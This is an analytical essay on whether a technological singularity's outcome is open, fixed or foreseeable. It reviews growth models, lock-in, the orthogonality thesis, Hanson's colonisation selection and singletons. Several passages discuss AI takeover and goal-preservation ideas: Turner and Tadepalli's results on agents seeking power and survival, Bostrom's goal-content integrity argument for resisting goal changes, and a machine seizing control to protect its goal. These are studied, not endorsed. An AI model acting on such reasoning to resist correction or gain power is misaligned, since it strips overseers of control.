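# Is the outcome of a technological singularity open or fixed, and can it be foreseen?

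## What does it mean for a singularity's outcome to be open or fixed?

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which superintelligent systems, which far exceed humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, appear and quickly transform the world. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

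The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future.

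Vinge's reason was partly that superhuman minds would be faster and partly that they would differ in kind. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more, which he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He suspected that most speculation about superintelligence was based only on weak superhumanity.

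The wall describes a limit on how much people on this side can work out, and it leaves open how many different futures could lie on the other side. Vinge thought that competition would bring about superhuman intelligence if it was possible at all, whatever governments did. But he compared its arrival to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and he thought people were free to set initial conditions that would make the aftermath more or less hostile to them. He conceded that the right nudge might not be clear to anyone. He therefore treated the arrival as fixed, the aftermath as open and foresight as poor, and a reader can accept any one of these views without accepting the others.

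### Growth, explosion and horizon

Part of the confusion comes from the word itself. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings from the literature:

- accelerating technological change
- technology that speeds up its own improvement
- Good's intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon, beyond which present knowledge cannot reach
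- a shift to a new form of organisation, as when one kind of being succeeds another
- a crisis that growing complexity and interconnection bring on
- the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and starts to slow
- progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which few if any people find plausible

He sorted most of these into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He noted that Vinge's essay mixes several meanings.

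The growth models that Sandberg reviewed show that growth can accelerate sharply and still be predictable. One of them describes knowledge X by the equation X′(t) = gX(t)^φ, where g sets the pace and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a definite time, 1 / [g(φ − 1)X₀^(φ−1)] after a start at X₀. Even for growth this extreme, anyone who knows g, φ and X₀ can calculate the date. (No real quantity becomes infinite. Sandberg's point is that such a model may fit well for a while and then stop applying.) The equation does not describe what people do with the knowledge. A person could therefore believe in very fast growth and reject the idea that it limits what we can foresee, or accept that limit and have no opinion about whether the outcome is open or fixed.

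In what theorists call a metasystem transition, separate systems merge under a higher level of control, as single cells did when they formed multicellular bodies. Sandberg wrote that a key issue is whether such transitions are convergent or divergent, that is, whether similar circumstances would produce similar forms of organisation or different ones.

### One valley, a few valleys or a plain

A ball rolling over a landscape can illustrate most of the terms needed to discuss whether an outcome is open or fixed. Its position represents the state of a civilisation. The slopes represent steady pressures, such as competition for resources, and an occasional push represents an event or a choice. Friction eventually brings the ball to rest.

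Suppose the landscape has one valley. Wherever the ball starts, it ends at the bottom, which makes the bottom an *attractor*: a state or pattern towards which a system moves from many starting points. The set of starting points that lead to an attractor is its *basin of attraction*, and here the basin is the whole landscape. A push changes only the ball's route and time of arrival. One of Sandberg's models works this way. If there is only a finite amount K to discover, knowledge X might follow X′(t) = r(K − X(t))X(t), which approaches K from any positive start. A civilisation that began late would end up knowing the same things as one that began early.

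Now suppose there are a few valleys, each with its own basin, separated by ridges. A light push decides where the ball ends up if it is near a ridge, but makes no difference if it is far down a slope. *Contingency* is how much the outcome depends on events or choices that could easily have gone differently, so it varies with the ball's position as well as the shape of the landscape. Someone could draw a landscape with fifty valleys and still think the outcome is nearly fixed, because the ball is already deep in one of them.

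A flat plain has no attractors, so the ball stops wherever the last push leaves it, and every push has a permanent effect. *Path dependence*, the lasting influence of earlier steps on where a process ends, is complete on the plain, partial among several valleys and absent in the single valley. Path dependence is easy to confuse with contingency. If a steady wind that nobody could have stopped carries the ball over a ridge, the ball's resting place depends on its path but involves little contingency.

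An *end state* is a lasting condition of civilisation, described at a stated level of detail. It can be a stable pattern of change, like the motion of a ball driven continually around a ring-shaped trough. A society that goes on holding elections for a million years has reached such a state. The picture of a ball has one serious defect, because a ball cannot alter the ground, whereas people, and any machines that succeed them, can raise or level the ridges.

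In each of these landscapes the ball may obey exact physical laws. In *Nature and history*, the philosopher Jeroen Bouterse (2016) argues that whether something could have gone otherwise is almost independent of whether the world is deterministic, although people often equate the two. Determinism concerns whether one exact state of the world permits one later state or several, while contingency concerns whether paths that begin close together spread apart or come together again. His example is the assassination attempt on Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. The description "someone tried to kill the archduke" fits many slightly different exact states of the world, including some in which he lives. If the histories that follow from these neighbouring states contain no world war, the war was contingent, even in a fully deterministic universe. If nearly all of them contain the war anyway,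 it was inevitable in a stronger sense than determinism alone implies.

In *Historical contingency*, Yemima Ben-Menahem had already treated contingency as a matter of degree. The more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and the less necessary it is. On her account, a contingent event can have causes and need not happen by chance. Bouterse draws the same lesson from historians of science such as Bruno Latour, who denied that the triumph of Louis Pasteur's doctrines was inevitable but explained at length how Pasteur won the allies who made it happen.

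### How finely to describe an outcome

The number of possible end states depends on which differences we count. "Earth's descendants have spread through the galaxy" may describe a single end state that a great many paths reach. That state splits into many if we also count what the descendants use all the matter for, such as farms, monuments, computers running happy minds, or computers running miserable ones. The same holds for the outbreak of war in 1914. A war among the European great powers at some point early in the twentieth century may have been hard to avoid, but a war that began that summer after a murder in Sarajevo depended on the events of one day.

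Merging two descriptions into a vaguer one can never increase the number of end states. Anyone can therefore make outcomes appear to converge by describing them loosely enough, or appear contingent by asking for the position of every atom. A claim that the future is open or fixed has no definite content until its author names the feature in question. Ben-Menahem returned to the connection between necessity and description in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), and Bouterse similarly says that disputes about inevitability depend partly on what counts as "significantly different".

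This resolves some apparent disagreements. One person may expect every advanced civilisation to gather energy on a vast scale, while another expects civilisations to differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and both may be right. Most people who care about the long-run future care about fairly fine-grained features: who or what is alive, how well their lives go, and who decides. They can learn rather little about these from evidence that civilisations converge in energy use.

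### Fixed is not the same as foreseeable

Openness concerns the range of possible outcomes, while foreseeability concerns what an observer knows about them. An outcome can be fixed even if nobody knows what it is, like a digit of π that no computer has reached yet. An outcome can also depend on a free choice and still be easy to predict, if everyone knows the person choosing.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, offer a thought experiment that helps separate how open an outcome is from how uncertain a forecaster is about it. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They imagine an observer who knows far more than we do and has watched millions of civilisations similar to ours, but who still treats practically unpredictable things such as the weather as random.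 The probabilities this observer would give measure openness. A human forecaster is also uncertain about what those probabilities are.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two end states, X and Y. She might think the outcome is open, with half of the civilisations like ours ending in X and half in Y. Or she might think it is fixed, with all of them ending in the same state, but not know which one. Her odds for our own future are the same in both cases, but her view of whether anyone's actions matter is different.

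Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations:

| | Observers can foresee it | Observers cannot foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | No civilisation expands faster than light, so the volume it can reach has a known limit | All reflective minds come to share one goal, but nobody today can tell which |
| **Contingent** | One of several groups gains control of the first superintelligence, and its aims are well known | Many projects run level, and small accidents decide which prevails and with what goals |

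The limit on expansion is a modest example. Sandberg points out that the reachable volume of space grows at most with the cube of time, so nothing that needs physical resources can grow exponentially forever. This prediction applies beyond Vinge's wall because it rests on physics and requires no understanding of the minds involved.

If all reflective minds shared a goal, that goal would be fixed but hidden, and study might in principle uncover it early. The outcome of a race among evenly matched projects is harder to foresee, because a forecaster would need to know about accidents that have not happened yet, and more knowledge of ethics or physics would not provide that.

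People most often overlook the case in which a group with well-known aims wins. Another group could easily have won, so the outcome is contingent. Before the winner emerges, a forecaster can say only what future would follow if a given group won. Afterwards, the forecast may be quite good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "track hypothesis" has this structure, since it holds that the future settles into one of a few courses according to whose values prevail. How well the outcome can be foreseen thus depends on the date and the observer, and forecasts can improve sharply while the outcome is still some way off.

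### Five positions on the long run

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list five claims about what will happen to intelligent life over millions or trillions of years, and these cover most of the ground in dispute:

- A: humanity almost certainly dies out within the next million years.
- B: Darwinian pressures spread intelligent life through the stars and push it quickly towards maximal reproductive fitness.
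- C: moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one particular "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- D: the choices of intelligent beings never become predictable, so that at no date could anyone say what they will do over the following thousand years.
- E: a civilisation can hold many of its features stable for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, and early events select the form.

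The extinction, reproductive fitness and moral convergence views each treat the outcome as an attractor, which the present situation already leads to from almost any nearby starting point. Their supporters disagree about what that outcome is and what drives the world towards it, which might be accumulated hazard, competition or argument. Extinction is an extreme case because nothing done afterwards can reverse it. On all three views, what people do now can change the timing and the details but little else.

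Permanent unpredictability is an unusual contingency view, in which events keep redirecting the future and no end state ever arrives. As worded, though, it is a claim about prediction, and prediction can fail at one level of description while succeeding at another. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a given day next July, yet July there will very probably be warmer than January. A civilisation whose choices nobody could predict might likewise stay within a narrow range for ever, so unpredictable choices alone don't show that the future is truly open.

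According to the claim that early events determine which of many stable futures occurs, the outcome is open now but will be stable later. The change happens through *lock-in*, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Extinction is also a lock-in by this definition.

The three authors defend this last position mainly by arguing that it is feasible, since AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for an extremely long time. They discuss only briefly whether people would want to build them. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, and they accept that someone could make a reasonable case for extinction, reproductive fitness or moral convergence as the probable outcome. They also say the future need not be very contingent from where we stand, since most humans might reach fairly similar ideas about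 what is good if they thought for long enough. This is a large concession, because many outcomes could be possible while nearly every realistic path leads to the same one. Showing that those outcomes are possible is much easier than showing how the realistic paths divide among them.

An outcome can be partly open and partly fixed. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, which would leave about two thirds of it remaining. He expects most of the fall to come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The figure is a personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will occur.

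All of this assumes that something like a singularity will happen, which some philosophers doubt. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that self-improvement would then carry them orders of magnitude beyond it at an accelerating rate. He points to one model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months, and he argues that such large claims about growth need correspondingly strong evidence. He objects that good ideas tend to become harder to find. By one estimate he cites, the research productivity behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only enormous increases in labour and money kept the doubling going. He also argues that a single component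 that resists improvement can hold back a whole system, that physical limits apply, and that capability may grow more slowly than the computing power behind it.

These are good reasons to distrust a curve extended over many orders of magnitude, but they bear less on whether the long-run future is open. If Thorstad is right, the change may be slower, and Vinge's wall may be further off or easier to see through. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume only roughly human-level AI and say that superintelligence does not seem important to their arguments, so a world without an intelligence explosion could still go from having many possible futures to having few.

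## Why might greater intelligence widen the range of outcomes?

In a 1998 email discussion of godlike posthuman minds, one contributor wrote that "the bandwidth of possible developments suddenly explodes". The economist Robin Hanson, in *Re: The Singularity*, asked why it should. *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Hanson, 1998) quotes Vinge's answer in the wider debate that September. Vinge wrote that, beyond the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that its progress would be harder to understand, the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted". But the fact that his two claims don't specify the form of the environment is no reason to think it could take many forms.

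The *flexibility argument* tries to supply that reason:

1. A more intelligent agent can bring about more states of the world if it aims at them. The size of this set of states is the agent's *flexibility*.
2. As the set grows, the agent's surroundings constrain the result less.
3. Intelligence does not determine an agent's *final goals*, the things it pursues for their own sake.
4. So the result depends on which goals hold power.

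Greater intelligence might widen the range of outcomes because more capable agents can change more of their surroundings, so the result depends more on what they want. Villagers with shovels have to build wherever the river leaves dry ground, but a country with engineers can dam the river, straighten it or bury it in a pipe. The layout of the country's valley a century later will therefore reflect a good deal of what its people wanted. The argument extends this to agents that could rearrange much more than a valley.

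Self-modification might widen the range further. An agent that can rewrite its own final goals could end up pursuing something that neither it nor its makers had in mind at the start, so even a complete list of the goals people might give machines could omit some outcomes.

I don't think any of these steps is obvious, and the conclusion doesn't yet show how much the goals of those who might hold power differ.

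### Redirecting a decision-maker

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) is the most direct formal work on step 1. It studies decision-makers with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, which scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Roughly, a decision-maker is *retargetable* if changing the setting can move it from one kind of outcome to another.

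The simplest case is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings. Either a nearby ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Each ending has a number, and Pac-Man chooses the ending with the highest. There are six ways to assign the numbers 10, 5 and 0 to the endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four. Whenever death has the 10, we can swap its number with the cherry's or the apple's, and Pac-Man will escape instead.

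To state this generally, let θ be the setting, let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the agent brings about something in A. A permutation φ reshuffles the entries of θ. The decision-maker is "simply retargetable" from A to B if one and the same φ works for every θ that favours A:

if f(B | θ) < f(A | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

Turner and Tadepalli prove that, among all the reshuffled versions of any setting, at least as many then favour B as favour A. If n reshuffles each turn A-favouring settings into B-favouring ones, and the results never coincide, they prove that at least n times as many versions favour B as favour A. The proof is by counting, as each version that favours A can be reshuffled into n versions that favour B, and no two A-favouring versions produce the same one. For Pac-Man, n is 2.

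The definition of "retargetable" is broad enough that the theorems apply to many agents nobody would call intelligent. A Pac-Man who picks his ending at random counts, because no setting makes death the likelier result and so there is nothing to redirect, but one who always runs into the ghost doesn't.

The link with intelligence comes from a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and rarely scores. Suppose each item has a fixed value, and the reward is the total value of the items the player holds at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room under any such reward, so changing the values makes no difference to where it goes. A different algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it trains an agent to stay in the first room with the key found there, the key must be worth more than the sword.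 Swapping the two values will make the algorithm train an agent that fetches the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores far better, to be even more retargetable. They speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them in this way.

This supports step 1, at least in games. When an agent can do very little, changing its goal doesn't change what happens.

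However, the theorems count every setting equally, whereas developers choose reward functions for particular purposes. If two thirds of the settings make Pac-Man escape, the next Pac-Man someone builds doesn't necessarily have a two-thirds chance of escaping. It is also not yet clear how to apply the stronger theorem to some realistic environments, such as partly observable worlds with infinitely many states.

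The answer also depends on what the rewards are attached to. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless he climbs down a ladder immediately. If we shuffle rewards among his five possible moves, some other move will usually be best. But when the rewards are shuffled among the situations he could be in much later, climbing down is usually best, because he has to survive to reach nearly all of them.

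In the ladder case, agents with very different targets would all climb down, which makes it harder to use this work purely as evidence that intelligence widens the range of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli stress that more retargetable agents choose more similar means, such as staying alive and gaining power, which is a form of instrumental convergence. Greater capability could widen the range of final outcomes while making the routes to them more similar.

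### How much the surroundings still decide

However intelligent a civilisation becomes, physics will still limit the resources it can have, but it restricts how the civilisation uses them much less tightly. Sandberg notes that physics limits the information any region can hold, to around 10^43 bits for a system with a mass of one kilogram and a size of one metre. This rules out infinite storage, but a store of n bits can have 2^n different contents, so even a small fraction of that limit would leave more possibilities than anyone could list.

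Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, offer an optimistic version of step 2. They expect technology to produce abundance, practically ending the shortages that force agents to compete. Everyone could take survival for granted. The physical constraints that have guided biological and social evolution would relax, and people's images, narratives and values would shape it instead. They imagine a great variety of humans, machines and organisations, each living by its own worldview and free to borrow parts of others. They argue that this future is realistic and desirable.

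Whether greater intelligence widens the range of outcomes depends a lot on whether resources are abundant. Sandberg's review includes an economic model by Hanson in which people can copy machine workers to meet demand. The number of minds grows very quickly, which leaves each mind with less to consume and may soon strain the available resources. The need to survive would then still constrain what everyone does, however intelligent they were.

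A more general difficulty is that an agent's surroundings include other agents. A chess player who improves can force more kinds of position on the same opponent, but gains no such freedom if the opponent improves just as much. Step 2 is therefore most convincing for an agent with no serious rivals, or for a group that can act together. Without coordination, a civilisation of very capable agents might have the physical means to bring about almost anything and still be unable to reach a state that all of them want, because none can reach it alone.

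### Does intelligence select the goal?

Step 3 is usually called the *orthogonality thesis*. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it was. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An agent could use this skill to cure diseases, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

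He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is about what is possible, and that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal could be very hard in practice.

The main objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right, and that this knowledge would move it to act accordingly. David Hume held that beliefs alone never motivate anyone without some desire, and if he was right the objection fails. But Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he gives three other ways in which it could survive:

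- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs motivate.
- High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it.
- Someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing resembling human beliefs and desires, yet still plans extremely well.

Bostrom uses a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that an agent can plan well without being reasonable. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational being would obey, a powerful planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

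I find this reply persuasive about what could exist.

 

It leaves open how often such planners would arise.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the original thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a narrower one. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient, and others would take planets' worth of material to write down. He excludes these and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

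Armstrong starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives but needs impossible amounts of computation. Such an agent, given any goal G, could design a smaller agent that pursues G and could exist in our world. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm is possible. They must also believe that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build one, and that the society could not even pursue G effectively itself, since Armstrong counts a society as a kind of algorithm too. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong. As for machines that humans could build, he notes that people have already had an enormous range of goals, from sainthood to serial murder, and thinks an AI could probably share any of them. He doesn't regard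 this last argument as a proof.

Armstrong says explicitly that his claim is about which agents can exist, not how goals and intelligence change together over time. Mark Waser, one of the opponents he mentions, holds that any AI that starts under some mild constraints will tend towards certain moralities. The distinction matters for the flexibility argument because the two men could both be right. A superintelligence might be possible for every goal, even if nearly all those that actually develop drift towards the same few goals.

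The way people build AI may also make the likely goals differ from the possible ones. Armstrong expects a particular team to use particular methods and aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a much stronger claim. It accepts that orthogonality is logically possible but calls it almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligence descended from large language models, arguing that such systems will carry the deep structure of human values. This is a claim about the effects of training, so it has to be tested with evidence about trained systems. If it is true, the range of likely goals is much narrower than the range of possible ones, though the orthogonality thesis still holds as a claim about what is possible.

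### Measuring the effect of goals

A little information theory makes the role of likely goals precise. Let O be the outcome and G the goal that ends up in power. The entropy H(O), measured in bits, expresses how widely the probability is spread over outcomes. It is zero if one outcome is certain and 2 bits if four outcomes are equally likely. It always splits into two parts:

H(O) = I(O;G) + H(O|G)

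The mutual information I(O;G) is the part of the spread in outcomes that disappears once we know which goal prevails. The conditional entropy H(O|G) is the part that remains, which comes from accidents, failures and anything else the goal doesn't determine.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the ruling agent could have any one of four goals, each with its own target state. If the agent fails to reach its target, a default state occurs instead. A weak agent reaches its target 10% of the time and a strong agent 99%. The table compares a case where the four goals are equally likely with one where a single goal has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each.

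| Ruling goal | Agent's success rate | H(O) | I(O;G) | H(O\|G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely | 10% | 0.67 bits | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Four equally likely | 99% | 2.06 bits | 1.98 | 0.08 |
| One at 0.97 | 10% | 0.49 bits | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| One at 0.97 | 99% | 0.32 bits | 0.24 | 0.08 |

When four goals are equally likely, greater capability triples the entropy of the outcome. The weak agent usually leaves the world in its default state whatever its goal, while the strong agent nearly always achieves its goal, so the outcome depends on which goal it has. When one goal is almost certain, the same increase in capability lowers the entropy, because the strong agent nearly always succeeds and there is little uncertainty about its goal.

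In this example, if s is the success rate, the entropy of the outcome is H(O) = s·H(G) + h(s), where H(G) is the entropy of the ruling goal and h(s) is the entropy of success or failure. Greater capability raises s, so it widens the range of outcomes only as far as the possible ruling goals differ. If only one goal could rule, H(G) is zero, and the s·H(G) term stays zero however high s is.

Even with four equally likely goals, entropy rises only until the agent succeeds 80% of the time. It peaks there at 2.32 bits because each of the five outcomes has a probability of 20%. At higher success rates, the default state becomes rarer and total entropy falls slightly, but the part that depends on the goal, I(O;G), keeps growing. To assess the influence of goals, it therefore helps to look at I(O;G) as well as total entropy.

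The entropy also depends on how finely we describe the outcome. If all four targets involve building on every available planet, and we ask only whether that happens, the entropy for the strong agent is 0.08 bits whichever goal it has.

The probabilities measure how open the outcome is only if they describe how often each goal would become dominant across civilisations like ours, rather than how uncertain a forecaster is. Bostrom suggests that we may be able to predict a machine's goal from what its designers want, if they are competent, or from the human brain it copies, if it is an emulation. Such a prediction could be good even if the outcome were contingent.

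### Intelligence without a fixed goal

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, reject the assumption made so far that an agent has a goal before it starts to act. The usual definition of intelligence, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Weinbaum and Veitas object that an agent with a given goal already has a partial view of the world, and that a universal goal would not help because anything the agent did for one part of it would damage another. They think general intelligence starts earlier, in the process by which a system separates itself from its surroundings and comes to have problems and goals. They call this process *open-ended intelligence*.

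In their view, values emerge from this process and keep changing. A system may keep most of its properties from one moment to the next but, after enough steps, become radically different from what it was. They call this a fluid identity and treat a stable identity as a special case, in which the system has almost crystallised or changes very slowly compared with its surroundings.

In *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes an open-ended intelligence as a system that tends both to maintain itself as a distinct individual and to turn itself into something beyond its present form. It may do the latter with only a crude idea of what its successor will be like. An observer can often say in hindsight what goal the system was pursuing, but Goertzel thinks it will generally be impossible or infeasible to say before such a change what the system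 will pursue afterwards. Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's work, concludes that if we see intelligence this way, the future looks "wide-open, complex and uncertain", as it always has.

If they are right, we can predict much less about the outcome from the first ruling goal. In the illustration, one goal has a 0.97 chance of ruling when the agent is strong. If there is also a one in five chance that the initial goal gives way to one of the four picked at random, the entropy of the outcome rises from 0.32 to about 1.01 bits. But if every goal eventually turns into the same one, entropy falls to 0.08 bits. Changing goals therefore widens the range of outcomes only if the changes lead in different directions. Weinbaum and Veitas's own example of an emerging value is the price of a good in a large market. Sellers start with different prices and gradually converge as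 they exchange information, so variety falls even though no goal was fixed in advance.

The strongest reply to open-ended intelligence is Bostrom's argument about *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. A woman devoted to protecting a forest would refuse a pill that made her want to cut it down, even if she knew she would be happy afterwards. The argument covers only final goals, since an intelligent agent will revise its plans and subgoals all the time.

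Bostrom lists four kinds of case in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- It may want others to trust it, and so make keeping its promises a final goal that they can verify.
- Others may care what its goals are, which gives it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It may already want to become a different sort of agent, such as a compassionate one.
- Part of its goal may cost more to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

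These exceptions allow for a good deal of change, but in each one the agent's present goals give it a reason to change. They offer less support for the more radical idea that a system will drift from its goals simply because it is intelligent.

Goertzel could answer that an agent that keeps to one goal isn't an open-ended intelligence. He argues that an open-ended intelligence wouldn't cover the universe in paperclips, the stock example of a pointless machine goal, because doing so would destroy its own individuality. He concedes that a paperclip maximiser may be possible, but he would classify it as a rogue physical process, like an atom bomb. This classification doesn't change which futures are possible. If a machine can plan well enough to take control of the future and protect its goal, the outcome will depend on that goal.

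Weinbaum and Veitas themselves say that once a system regulates its values, those values resist change. Their view is a reason to expect wide and continuing variation only if the most powerful systems remain fluid. A single system with a stable goal could end the variation if it gained enough power over the others.

A machine may not always protect its goals from change. Bostrom remarks that humans often seem content to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Likewise, if a machine's goals are spread across a huge trained network and it cannot state them, it may not notice when they change, and it may have no clear version to protect.

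## Could competition and shared means lead to the same end state?

Unnoticed changes in goals matter more when machines copy themselves and the copies compete for energy and materials. Altered versions that grow faster than others will make up more of the population in each generation, whether or not anyone wants that. This selection can act as an attractor, because populations that start out very different all end up dominated by whichever type grows fastest.

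A small advantage is enough. Suppose one type makes up 0.1% of a population and grows 1% more per generation than the rest. Its odds (its share divided by everyone else's) start at 1 to 999 and rise by a factor of 1.01 each generation. They reach 1 to 1, which is half the population, after

n = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694 generations.

After another 694 generations, the type has a 99.9% share. The first 694 generations would take about 17,000 years for humans, at 25 years per generation, and less than two years for software that copied itself once a day.

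The calculation assumes that copies resemble their originals, the advantage persists and nobody intervenes. If the advantage disappears after ten generations, the type's share grows from 0.1% to about 0.11% and then stops growing.

The end state also depends on which traits help a type to last. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so those that survive to settle the galaxy will be peaceful. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis thought the limits of growth would leave only civilisations that had given up material goals for spiritual ones. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes both arguments but uses selection to reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

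### A race for empty stars

In Hanson's model, small craft called seeds land at an "oasis", such as a star, grow a colony there and send out more seeds. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that each colony is free to act on its own values, and that whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it. He also assumes that nobody travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that the wave of colonisation has spread for long enough for selection to take effect.

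If a colony at the very front of the wave could expect to found two new colonies, it could launch its seeds a little earlier, send fewer of them and still keep up its numbers. Colonies that did this would pull ahead and become the new front. The process stops only when, on average, just one of the seeds a front colony launches survives to found another. By then the front is moving at the highest speed anyone can sustain, and colonists who paused to do something they enjoyed more have fallen behind it.

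Hanson expects any stragglers behind the front who keep their ancestors' preferences to hurry after it instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, since resources that can't support rapid growth would stay unused.

Nobody has observed such a wave. Hanson points to a 1984 computer simulation of interstellar colonisation in which selection effects appeared even over fairly small distances. His own model predicts a visible "wall" of activity far away and perhaps debris nearby. He said that astronomers had neither found these nor ruled them out. He also notes that slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences might follow the first, which may be the most serious gap in the model. If they did, the front would be uniform, but most of the settled volume might not be.

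The number of generations matters too. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, whereas long-range colonisation might need only a few. A 1% advantage per generation multiplies a type's odds by more than 400 million over 2,000 generations, but by only about 1.1 over ten.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagined a similar process among minds that run on computers, copy themselves easily and hand over parts of their thinking to specialised modules. If play, curiosity or even consciousness used resources without giving any advantage, minds without them would multiply faster. The scenario assumes free competition among such minds, with no authority to change which traits are rewarded. It also assumes that the things people value are a handicap, and nobody knows whether this is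 true of consciousness.

### Goals that can wait

Selection can favour one goal over another only if the two lead to different rates of growth, and an intelligent agent can grow quickly as a means to another goal. A coloniser that ultimately wants the universe to contain happy people could expand as fast as possible, put off making anyone happy until there was almost nothing left to reach, and then use all its resources to do so. Until then, it would behave just like a coloniser that cared only about expansion.

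Carrying the extra goal might barely slow an interstellar probe, which already needs engines, shielding, a factory and a vast amount of technical knowledge. If a few more instructions slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years, far less than the random differences in the distances between stars. If the growth handicap per generation were equally small, probes without the extra goal would need about seven trillion generations to go from 0.1% of the population to half. The expansion of the universe would end the competition long before then, because it is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Machines can also compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals need not mutate as genes do.

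If agents compete equally well whatever their goals, selection leaves those goals in roughly the proportions they had at the start. The agents behave alike while competing, but the end state depends on which agents entered the competition and how early.

Some goals can't be postponed, though. A coloniser that refuses to dismantle inhabited planets, or to build workers that suffer, is at a disadvantage everywhere it settles. So is one that wants each generation to live well. Competition would therefore favour goals that can be postponed and that place few restrictions on the means, even if it didn't favour making happy people over making paperclips.

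Patience also helps only if the winners can eventually stop competing. If attackers can easily take over a settled star, its owners may have to keep putting resources into weapons for ever. But if defence is much easier than attack, which the distances between stars might ensure, each owner can use what it holds as it likes. The whole argument depends on how hard attack is compared with defence, and there is no good evidence about that yet.

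### An authority that ends the race

Someone might also end the competition. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies were within reach.

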